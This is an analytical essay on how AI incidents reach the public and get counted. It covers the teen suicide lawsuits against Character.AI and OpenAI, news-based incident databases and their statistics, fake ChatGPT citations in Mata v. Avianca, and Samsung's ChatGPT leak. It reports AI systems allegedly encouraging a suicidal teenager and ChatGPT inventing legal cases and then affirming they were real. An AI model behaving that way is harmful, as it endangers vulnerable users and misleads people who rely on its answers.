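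Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

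| Date | Response | Time since Garcia's suit | Time since the Raines' suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Character.AI announces new safety features | Same day | |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for under-18s | 7 weeks | |
| January 2025 | A California senator introduces SB 243 | 3 months | |
| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI describes weaknesses in its safeguards and plans repairs | 10 months | Same day |
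| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders seven companies to supply information | 11 months | 16 days |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | 11 months | 34 days |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243 | 12 months | 48 days |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | 13 months | 3 months |
| January 2026 | OpenAI starts wide use of age prediction | 15 months | 5 months |
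| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | 22 months | 12 months |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI | 24 months | 14 months |

Both companies responded to the lawsuits rather than to the deaths themselves. Setzer's mother sued almost eight months after his death, and Raine's parents sued four and a half months after their son's. In Kasperson's terms, the lawsuits were the amplification stations. Conversations with a chatbot are private, so there is little for anyone to amplify until a family finds them and makes them public.

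In its first response, OpenAI offered condolences and acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its content-blocking software sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. A week later, it announced a 120-day plan. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI had begun sending some conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models, which applied its safety guidelines more consistently.

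The FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, asked how companies tested companion chatbots, limited children's use of them and made money from engagement. It used its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025) notes that one commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, had already called for a study of companion bots and children's mental health. The idea for the inquiry therefore did not come from the Raines' suit, though the suit may have hastened it.

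California's SB 243 was also introduced before Raine's death. It took effect in January 2026 and requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed by violations can sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243, because he feared the stricter bill could amount to a ban on minors' use of such products.

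Character.AI went further than the law required by ending open-ended chat for minors. OpenAI still allows teenagers to use ChatGPT, but in a separate version from adults. Its software estimates a user's age from clues like the kinds of questions they ask, and moves anyone it classifies as a minor to the teenage version. That version blocks romantic chat and must not suggest that it has feelings, according to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026). Parental controls still work only if both parent and child opt in.

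Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, found no ruling as of 25 October 2026 that held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, on terms that are not on the docket, and the case ended in October without a trial. The litigation had amplified the risk, but ending it without a trial removed one of the best chances to examine the evidence in public.

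### Four of the five criteria

Concern is easy to establish, since OpenAI now faces dozens of private suits. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents families, announced one of the latest in October, over the death of a 15-year-old. But concern alone doesn't distinguish a panic from a sensible response to bad news.

There is plenty of hostility too. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused OpenAI of hurting children and lying to Iowans. Idaho's complaint, quoted in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), blames the company for "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", though the complaint concerns rogue AI agents as well as teenagers. OpenAI is a very different target from Cohen's Mods and Rockers, who were young people with little power to answer their accusers. It has lawyers, lobbyists and a press office. Although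 public anger at a large company can be unfair, it is sometimes the only pressure that works.

Officials broadly agree on the danger but less on the remedy. The FTC's vote was 3–0, and 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about children's safety the day before the Raines sued. Yet only eight states joined the October 2026 action, compared with 42 attorneys general in the 2023 litigation against Meta. Seven of the eight states had Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Newsom's veto shows the same division over remedies.

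Volatility fits the chatbot cases worst. The alarm began suddenly, but it was still growing two years after Garcia's suit. In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a wider consumer protection investigation, as reported in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Goode and Ben-Yehuda allow for panics that leave laws and organisations behind, so persistence does not rule out a panic, though it does count against the idea that the public would soon lose interest.

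That leaves disproportion, on which the whole diagnosis depends.

### What the denominators can show

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts this at 1.2 million people a week, based on 800 million users. OpenAI cautioned that the estimate was rough. Signs this rare are hard to count. If the detection software wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would have been flagged by mistake.

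Even a perfect count would not show how many deaths ChatGPT caused. People who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is free and available at three in the morning. The 0.15 percent estimate does not include what happened to them afterwards, or what would have happened if they had talked to a friend, searched the web or told nobody. The estimate could be the same even if a chatbot prevented many deaths and caused many others.

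According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 1,950 Americans aged 14 to 18 died by suicide in 2021, or 9 per 100,000. A 2025 survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, cited by ABC News, found that half of US teenagers used AI companions regularly. If these teenagers faced the average risk and chatbots had no effect on it, about 975 regular users would die by suicide each year. Some would leave behind long and distressing chat histories. Such histories can prove that a chatbot responded badly, but not that chatbots raise the death rate.

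National statistics would not reveal a modest effect in either direction. If regular use raised or lowered the risk by 5 percent, annual deaths would rise or fall by about 49. That difference would matter enormously, but chance alone typically moves a total of 1,950 by about 44 (its square root) from one year to the next, and other causes move it further.

The public evidence is also skewed toward harm, because a bereaved family may make a conversation public by suing, but someone whom a chatbot persuaded to call a crisis line has little reason to publish theirs.

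### Studies of harm and benefit

Researchers have mostly studied the chatbots' answers or their users' moods, which are much easier to measure than deaths. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), Ryan McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. None directly answered the questions that clinicians rated as most dangerous, but the chatbots did not reliably distinguish between intermediate levels of risk. The researchers asked each question on its own, so they did not test the long conversations in which OpenAI says its safeguards weaken.

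According to KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm*, OpenAI measured about 65 percent fewer unsatisfactory responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm after its October 2025 update. Clinicians who reviewed difficult test cases found 52 percent fewer unsatisfactory responses than with the older GPT-4o model. This is good evidence that the product improved, but it also means that the earlier version had a great deal of room for improvement while hundreds of millions of people were using it.

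The clearest evidence of benefit comes from a chatbot built for therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College assigned 210 adults either to use the chatbot for four weeks or to wait. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent, more than in the waiting group. But staff supervised the conversations, unlike those on Character.AI or ChatGPT.

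The findings for ordinary chatbots are more mixed. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty said it had stopped them from attempting suicide, but the survey had no comparison group and could not include anyone who had died. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, followed 981 adults for four weeks. The heaviest users of ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

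These studies cannot settle whether chatbots cause more teenage suicides than they prevent. The strongest of them, the trial, tested a different product in adults.

### Does the word "panic" assume the answer?

The sociologist P. A. J. Waddington made the main objection to the theory in *Mugging as a Moral Panic* (1986). Stuart Hall and colleagues had described Britain's alarm over mugging in the 1970s as a panic, and Waddington replied that they had no standard for a proportionate reaction. People who call a reaction a panic have already decided that it is excessive, and in practice the word often means only that they do not share the concern.

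Goode and Ben-Yehuda answer that disproportion can be tested. They look for invented or exaggerated figures, for equally serious harms that receive less attention, and for attention that rises when the harm does not. They also accept that some threats are too uncertain to judge. In the introduction to the 2002 edition of *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, Cohen adds that calling something a moral panic means people have exaggerated its extent or importance, not that it never happened.

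These tests don't settle whether the reaction to chatbots is a moral panic. Calling the 1.2 million people ChatGPT's victims would be an exaggeration, but the estimate came from OpenAI, which did not describe them that way. Most teenage suicides receive far less attention than these two, which suggests panic. But ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and had 800 million weekly users three years later, so attention may have grown simply because exposure did. The reply to Waddington succeeds in principle, but in this case neither the claim of moral panic nor the claim that the reaction is proportionate has been proven.

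### Panic or overdue correction

The case for calling the response a moral panic is that two heartbreaking stories led to changes in products used by millions before anyone knew whether the products raised the risk of suicide. Each institution then added to the alarm. Amplified risks also have secondary effects, such as liability and lost trust. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). It is unclear how much the suicide cases contributed.

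On the other reading, companies had released products that imitate friendship without adequately protecting teenagers, and the lawsuits forced them to correct this. The short delays in the table support this reading. OpenAI launched parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued, so probably no great technical obstacle had prevented an earlier launch, though the company may already have been working on the controls.

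Better handling of suicidal conversations was overdue, since it was clear before Raine's death that some of ChatGPT's users would be suicidal. The change is a small burden compared with a death, barely affects other users, and was worth making whether chatbots do more harm or more good on balance. Most of SB 243 is justified for the same reasons, although there is little evidence that a reminder every three hours changes much.

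The age limits are harder to judge. Fortune reports that Common Sense Media found some protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product. That restriction would remove the chatbot's benefits for teenagers along with its harms, and some teenagers would move to services with weaker safeguards. A complete ban is justified only if the harm it prevents outweighs the lost benefits and the harm from those other services, and existing studies cannot establish that. Researchers could learn more from Character.AI's ban because it took effect on a known date. Deaths among its former users would be too few to reveal much, but researchers could measure those users' symptoms, sleep and use of other services.

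## How news coverage decides which incidents are counted

The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine became widely known because their families sued. Few AI incidents lead to a lawsuit, and most enter the public record only if a journalist writes about them. Volunteers or software then turn the news story into a database entry, analysts add up the entries, and other journalists report the total. The total therefore depends on what journalists choose to cover as well as on how much harm AI does.

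Counting incidents in the AIID gives each one the same weight, however much harm it did. In Incident 1269, a Waymo taxi ran over a cat named KitKat in San Francisco. In Incident 1256, fraudsters used deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of real people's faces or voices, and reportedly took 500 million Swedish kronor (roughly $50 million) from 5,000 investors. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists both among 108 entries added to the database between November 2025 and January 2026.

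### From news story to database entry

Ledford (2025) explains in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* that members of the public submit news reports to the AIID, and that each report belongs to one incident, which may have many reports. By October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. By the end of July 2026 the incident numbers had reached 1618, as Atherton's August roundup shows. Editors number incidents when they add them, not when the incidents happen. The batch that included the KitKat incident also included an event from 2020, so a rise in the number of incidents added in a quarter doesn't necessarily mean that more happened in that quarter.

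The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, uses software to find and classify AI incidents in the news. Its monitor draws on Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models read summaries of about 1,000 AI-related events a day and discard those that involve neither harm nor plausible harm. They then classify each article and give the event the most common label. If two of three articles about an accident focus on what could have happened, the monitor records the accident as a hazard, even if the third describes an injury. Finally, a model uses three articles from highly ranked outlets to write the title, the summary and details such as severity.

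The software adds new articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to form a separate event, although the software also merges similar entries. A long court case could therefore produce several entries, while an accident that reporters soon stop covering produces one.

In September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 17,629 incidents and hazards, roughly 11 times as many entries as the AIID. One reason is that the monitor includes things that are hardly events. Three of its hazards, dated 12 and 13 September 2026, consist of public statements by AI executives, and two of them appear to describe the same call to slow AI development. The monitor also classes an older entry, *AI-Generated Deepfakes Cause Widespread Harm and Security Risks* (2023), as an incident, though it is a collection of general articles about deepfakes.

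### What journalists cover

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied which AI harms reach the news. They gathered English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to extract the harms each article described. The model found harms in 16,312 articles.

| Type of risk | Share of articles |
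|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and election deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as emotional harm and over-reliance | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual deepfakes and hate speech | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one article can describe several risks. Allaham and colleagues were surprised that cognitive and content-safety risks received so little attention, given how badly they can hurt individuals. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent of articles against 6.8) and environmental risks less often (0.7 against 2.4). Outlets with little political bias covered almost every type of risk less than either group. In a follow-up study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment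 with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos found that right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious uses of AI, and left-leaning ones about its social, economic and environmental effects.

These figures describe only coverage. The researchers had no independent measure of harm to compare them with, so they could not tell which harms the press exaggerates or neglects. Their sample also leaves out Latin America and most paywalled articles. They dropped half of their 12 risk categories because the language model did not identify them reliably enough. One of the dropped categories covers malfunctions and service interruptions, which many people would think of first as AI incidents.

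Ledford gives a more specific reason to suspect a bias. Strikes by Hollywood actors and writers who feared that AI would replace them received heavy coverage, regardless of how exposed the industry was to harm. Ledford found that 35 percent of the entries involving American workers in the OECD's monitor were future threats, compared with 25 percent of all entries. The monitor may therefore be more likely to include a possible future harm to film stars than a harm that warehouse workers have already suffered. But Ledford did not measure how many workers AI had harmed in each industry, so this bias is plausible but unproven.

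### One count, three explanations

A count of incidents combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = rate × exposure × reporting share

The rate and exposure are the same as in the formula for expected harm. The reporting share is the fraction of incidents that anyone records. Abraham and colleagues give these three factors as the reason a raw count does not measure risk.

Suppose delivery robots injure 20 pedestrians a month in a large city, and newspapers report one injury in five. A database that relies on the newspapers will normally gain four entries a month. One month it gains nine. If the injuries are independent of one another, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how random events scatter around an average. When the average is λ, the probability of exactly *k* entries is

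e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

With an average of four, the probability of nine or more entries is about 2 percent, so chance is a poor explanation for the jump. Three other explanations are better.

| What has changed | Actual injuries per month | Expected entries | Probability of nine or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 4 | 2% |
| The rate has doubled | 40 | 8 | 41% |
| Exposure has doubled | 40 | 8 | 41% |
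| The reporting share has doubled | 20 | 8 | 41% |

Nine entries in a month would be ordinary in any of the last three rows, but the right response depends on which row applies. If the rate has doubled, the robots have become more dangerous and their maker needs to find out why. If exposure has doubled, each trip is as safe as before, but twice as many people are getting hurt, and a safeguard that was too expensive for a small fleet may now be worthwhile. If the reporting share has doubled, perhaps because one bad injury sent journalists looking for others, the risk per trip and the number of injuries are both unchanged.

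The factors can also move in opposite directions. If the robots have a third fewer incidents per trip while the number of trips doubles and the reporting share rises by half, the expected number of database entries doubles from 4 to 4 × 2/3 × 2 × 3/2 = 8, even though each trip is safer.

Chance becomes a better explanation for a jump in one category's count when someone watches many categories at once. If 14 independent categories each average four entries a month, the probability that at least one will reach nine in a given month is about 26 percent. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks 14 themes, but chance is much less likely to double a count that is usually large.

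Journalists often report the raw count. In *TIME*, Booth (2026) wrote that AI's potential to cause harm had "become clearer", and cited the AIID. Incident reports had risen by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and reports from the first ten months of 2025 had already exceeded the total for 2024. But the number of people using AI also grew rapidly in those years, so incidents per user could easily have fallen while the count rose. Incidents per user could also have risen faster than the count if editors had lost interest in chatbot mistakes and stopped running stories about them.

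The OECD tries to correct for this by comparing incidents with the volume of AI news. In January, OECD (2026) reported that incidents were rising in number but stable relative to all AI-related events in the media. By September, the OECD said they had fallen as a share of AI news. This comparison is a useful correction for growing interest in AI, but it does not measure exposure, because more stories about AI companies' share prices would lower the figure without making anyone safer.

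### Robotaxis in two records

In California, a news-based count of incidents can be checked against a compulsory one, which is rarely possible. Companies that test self-driving cars on the state's public roads must report each collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with the self-driving-car incidents in the AIID.

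The number of incidents the AIID recorded each month had almost no relationship to the number of collision reports the state received. Over 85 months, the AIID never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 reports. The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for a two-month delay in news coverage raised it only to 0.199, and no delay or lead of up to six months produced a statistically significant result.

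The researchers also used each record to sort the months into six phases of risk. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3 percent of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was therefore

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, although the researchers say companies reported at least one collision every month.

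In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AIID, however, self-driving-car incidents were 0.37 standard deviations higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute this to a burst of media coverage. Someone who watched only the AIID might have thought the suspension had made matters worse. But the rise could have been due to chance, as could the changes around all 17 events the researchers tested.

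The comparison has other weaknesses. The AIID series includes cases that could never appear in California's collision reports, such as incidents in other states and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Some of the mismatch comes from comparing different things. The dates are also inconsistent. The paper gives the overlap as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months rather than 85.

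A more basic problem is that the AIID's numbers are so small that they would correlate weakly with collisions even if journalists picked their stories at random. If collisions average nine a month, with a standard deviation of five, and the press reports a random one in 15, the expected correlation is only about 0.4. The observed 0.123 is lower, but with so few months the margin of error runs from about −0.1 to 0.3. The study is good evidence that the AIID's monthly counts are a poor guide to collisions, but weaker evidence that journalists' preferences are the reason.

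Abraham and colleagues also adjusted for mileage. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and the AIID recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The raw count hardly changed, while the rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. The researchers suggest that the incidents reflect the growing number of cars on the road rather than growing danger. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), meaning that a trend at least this strong would appear more than a quarter of the time even if the true rate were constant. Dividing by mileage also doesn't correct for changes in the share of incidents that get reported, so the rate could fall because the cars became safer or because reporters lost interest in minor crashes.

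Reading the entries worked better than counting them. From the AIID's reports alone, the researchers identified the main changes in how many self-driving cars Californians encountered: Waymo's first recorded collision in 2016, Cruise's first appearance in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. But they already knew the industry's history, so it is unclear whether experts could do the same with a less familiar technology. The database's severity ratings were little help because they concern national security rather than injuries. As a result, none of the 75 self-driving-car incidents has the highest rating, not even Uber's fatal crash in 2018.

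### How a blog post became a "study"

Atherton, an editor at the AIID, published the roundup of 108 new entries on the database's blog on 2 February 2026. Under the heading "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model", Atherton described a recurring scheme in which a fake politician or celebrity endorses an investment. The examples came from Thailand, Sweden, Guernsey and elsewhere, and five involved Elon Musk. Atherton referred to an "industrial fraud stack" but gave no rate and no estimate of how many frauds used deepfakes.

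Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later the *Guardian* ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". On 9 February, TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) also credited "a study by the AI Incident Database". The claim about industrial fraud was Atherton's own, but the word "study" made a summary of news stories sound like a measurement. Abraham and colleagues see the episode as a sign of how much the public wants such verdicts, and of the responsibility to get them right. Their criticism was partly self-criticism, since one of them, Sean McGregor, belongs to the organisation that runs the database.

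Journalists had reported the frauds, an editor had summarised their reports, and other journalists had then reported the summary. A reader who remembered some of the original stories could easily have taken the headline as independent confirmation of them. An article like the *Guardian*'s can also be counted as a new incident, since the OECD's monitor has classed general articles about deepfakes as an incident.

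The headline may still have been right, since complaints to the FBI about AI-related crimes suggest that AI-assisted fraud is widespread. Those complaints come from people who reported the crimes themselves, not from newspapers. The 108 entries could not have shown that such fraud was widespread, because they would look much the same whether deepfakes played a part in one fraud in ten or one in a thousand.

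### In defence of news-based databases

The people who run these databases know about the problem, and the AI Incident Database has published an examination of how political bias, conflicts of interest and readers' tastes may shape its data. The argument for keeping the databases going is that nobody else records most of these harms. California can demand collision reports because it controls access to its roads. No authority gathers similar reports from schools about pupils making sexual deepfakes of classmates, or from courts about judges drafting rulings with ChatGPT, but Atherton lists examples of both.

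Journalists are also more independent than the companies whose products they investigate. A company assessing its own product may prefer to look for problems it can easily fix. Allaham and colleagues point to journalists' reporting on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and on COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend.

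For some purposes, the bias in news coverage is what needs to be measured. The OECD describes its website as a "media discourse monitor". Understanding why officials acted against Cruise, for example, requires knowing what they and the voters were reading at the time, and a record of media attention shows this better than a list of collisions.

Some uses of an incident do not require a denominator. In Incident 1337, a Waymo robotaxi in Los Angeles reportedly drove with a person trapped, undetected, in its trunk. An engineer can learn from one reliable report that this can happen and that the car needs some way to detect it. The engineer would need a rate to decide how much to spend on the fix.

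Official records also capture only a share of incidents. The FBI's count leaves out victims who never file a complaint, and the AI Incident Database already had deepfake cases going back to 2017 when the bureau began counting AI-related fraud.

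## How lawyers, security officers and insurers pass incidents on to companies

A company may change its rules because of an AI incident it had no part in. It often hears about the incident from its lawyers, security officers or insurers, whose work includes knowing what has gone wrong elsewhere. They talk about some incidents for years and ignore others, and this affects which kinds of failure companies prepare for.

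### Why professions repeat the same cases

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become alike, even when this does not make them work better. They identified three pressures. Governments, customers and suppliers can force an organisation to conform. Managers who don't know what works copy organisations that seem successful. Professionals bring the same ideas to every employer because they have similar training and belong to the same networks.

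When an AI system at another company causes a new kind of leak, a security officer seldom knows how likely one is at her own company, but she can find out within a day what her counterparts have done. Security officers attend the same conferences and subscribe to the same alerts, so she will probably hear the same advice several times. Insurers and customers may also ask in questionnaires whether the company has a policy on chatbots, and the easiest way to be able to answer yes is to copy another company's policy.

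Professionals risk less blame by copying others' precautions than by relying on their own judgement. A security officer who copies a needless precaution wastes some of her colleagues' time, and few will complain. If she ignores a case that the whole profession knows, she may have to defend that choice in court. In an opinion quoted by Legal Newsline, the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court that covers Texas, warned lawyers that they can no longer plead ignorance of the risks of unchecked AI drafting. The same reputational pressure strengthens availability cascades, and here professionals could also lose their licences.

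An incident loses detail as professionals pass it on. A law firm sends its clients a short alert, a compliance officer turns the alert into a line on a checklist, and that line becomes a policy that new employees follow without having heard of the incident. A rule such as "Confirm that every cited case exists" is easy to follow and audit, but it is based on the most striking feature of one failure, whether or not most failures happen that way.

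### Mata v. Avianca and the courts

That line comes from Roberto Mata's personal injury lawsuit against the airline Avianca. In 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The Fifth Circuit later recounted that one of these decisions named a real Fifth Circuit judge, Patrick Higginbotham, on the panel. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers, as Hicks recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026).

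By then Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, had already ordered lawyers to attest either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human had checked the AI's wording against print reporters or traditional legal databases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates* reproduces the order.

It is hard to show that Mata caused this order. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* says federal judges began issuing such orders in response to the case. But a law firm's commentary from the time, Hunton's *Will Mandatory Generative AI Use Certifications Become The Norm In Legal Filings?*, says only that Starr's order "may be at least in part a response". Starr's stated reasons were general. He wrote that chatbots make up quotations and citations, and that their programmers, unlike lawyers, have sworn no oath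 to set aside their biases. Above the Law (2023) covered the order on 31 May, three weeks before Castel imposed sanctions, so Starr could have been reacting to news about the brief but not to the sanctions.

Other links are better documented. A client alert from the law firm McGuireWoods described the "now infamous" case and Starr's order together. Chad Ruback, a Dallas appellate lawyer, told The Texas Lawbook that he first learned from news of Mata that ChatGPT invents things. Judges also copied one another openly. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo of Texas, for example, referred to another judge's order when she reminded lawyers that whoever signs a document is responsible for it, according to Law360. A few judges had gone further and banned AI drafting.

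The Fifth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to consider a rule specifically on generative AI, after what The Texas Lawbook called a flurry of orders from lower courts. It withdrew the proposal when commenters argued that existing discipline was adequate. Their argument had merit, since federal rules already made lawyers answerable for what they sign. In a 2024 formal opinion, the American Bar Association similarly applied lawyers' existing duties of competence and candour to AI. Florida has since adopted its own rule. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), it requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

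### Whether the famous case changed practice

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison hoped the story would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, but he later called this naive (Willison, 2025). The best evidence comes from Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris who keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinations, the false material that AI systems present as fact. The database held 149 cases in June 2025, according to eDiscovery Today (2025), and an estimated 712 by the end of December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). It omits invented citations that no judge noticed or wrote about.

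The number of cases may now be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. He credits better AI models and tools rather than more careful lawyers, and thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered".

Late additions may explain some or all of the fall. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database had only about 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin seems to have added roughly a quarter of the older cases after that. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

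AI hallucination cases have risen steeply among American lawyers, the people Mata should have warned most clearly. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a software vendor's tally from Charlotin's data, lists 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases by early September 2026 (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 eight weeks later (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

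These counts don't prove that Mata had no effect, because lawyers' use of AI and the share of mistakes that get reported have changed too. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96 percent of summer associates at law firms used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 percent a year earlier, and each of them may be using it for more tasks. Judges who know about Mata are also more likely to check citations. The case could therefore have made lawyers more careful while increasing the number of mistakes that courts catch. But awareness was not enough to prevent the mistake, since hundreds of lawyers made it after their profession's best-known warning about it.

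Most of the decisions worldwide involve people representing themselves, who do not receive law firms' alerts or take ethics courses. Eight days before Castel's ruling, another court dealt with fake citations from one such plaintiff in *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*. That case was more typical than Castel's, but it never became famous. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, notes that the problem has also persisted among lawyers, despite judges' standing orders, formal opinions and ethics courses.

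A remedy that didn't depend on professional networks would also reach these litigants. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson consider having software check citations for the courts. Such a check could catch an invented case no matter who filed it.

### Samsung's leak and the bans on ChatGPT

In March 2023 Samsung's semiconductor division allowed its staff to use ChatGPT. Within 20 days, employees had leaked confidential material three times. According to CIO Dive, one employee entered faulty source code to find a fix, another entered code for identifying defective equipment, and a third entered a meeting transcript to get minutes. Samsung responded by limiting each prompt to 1,024 bytes, or about 170 words of English.

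On 1 May, Samsung went further and banned ChatGPT and other AI tools in one of its biggest divisions. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the company's memo mentioned the leak and warned that data on outside servers was hard to retrieve or delete and might reach other users. In a staff survey the month before, 65 percent of respondents said the tools posed a security risk. The semiconductor division, where the leaks had happened, restricted the tools but did not ban them entirely, according to KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*.

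It would be easy to credit the leak with that year's other corporate bans, but several of them came first.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | Amazon warns staff against uploading confidential information to chatbots |
| 22 February 2023 | Bloomberg reports that JPMorgan has restricted ChatGPT |
| 11 March 2023 | Samsung's semiconductor division allows ChatGPT |
| 30 March 2023 | A Korean magazine reports three leaks there |
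| 1 May 2023 | Samsung announces a temporary ban in another division |
| 19 May 2023 | *Fortune* reports that Apple has restricted ChatGPT |
| 12 June 2026 | Samsung's device division officially allows ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude |

JPMorgan restricted employees' use of ChatGPT under its normal controls on outside software, not in response to a particular incident, according to the source quoted in InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan reins in workers' use of ChatGPT* (2023). Two days later, Estrada's *A major bank has banned ChatGPT* (2023) asked in its headline whether other companies should do the same. Visbanking's *Major Banks Restricting Use of ChatGPT* lists five more banks that restricted it, including Goldman Sachs and Citigroup. They may have copied JPMorgan, or they may have decided separately, since banks have similar duties to protect customers' data.

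The clearest documented effect of Samsung's ChatGPT leak was on Samsung itself. Fox Business' *Samsung employees reportedly leaked sensitive info on ChatGPT by accident* reports that the leaks came after the company lifted an earlier ban on ChatGPT. Apple's restriction followed the leak, but Apple gave Fortune (2023) no comment, so only the order of events connects the two.

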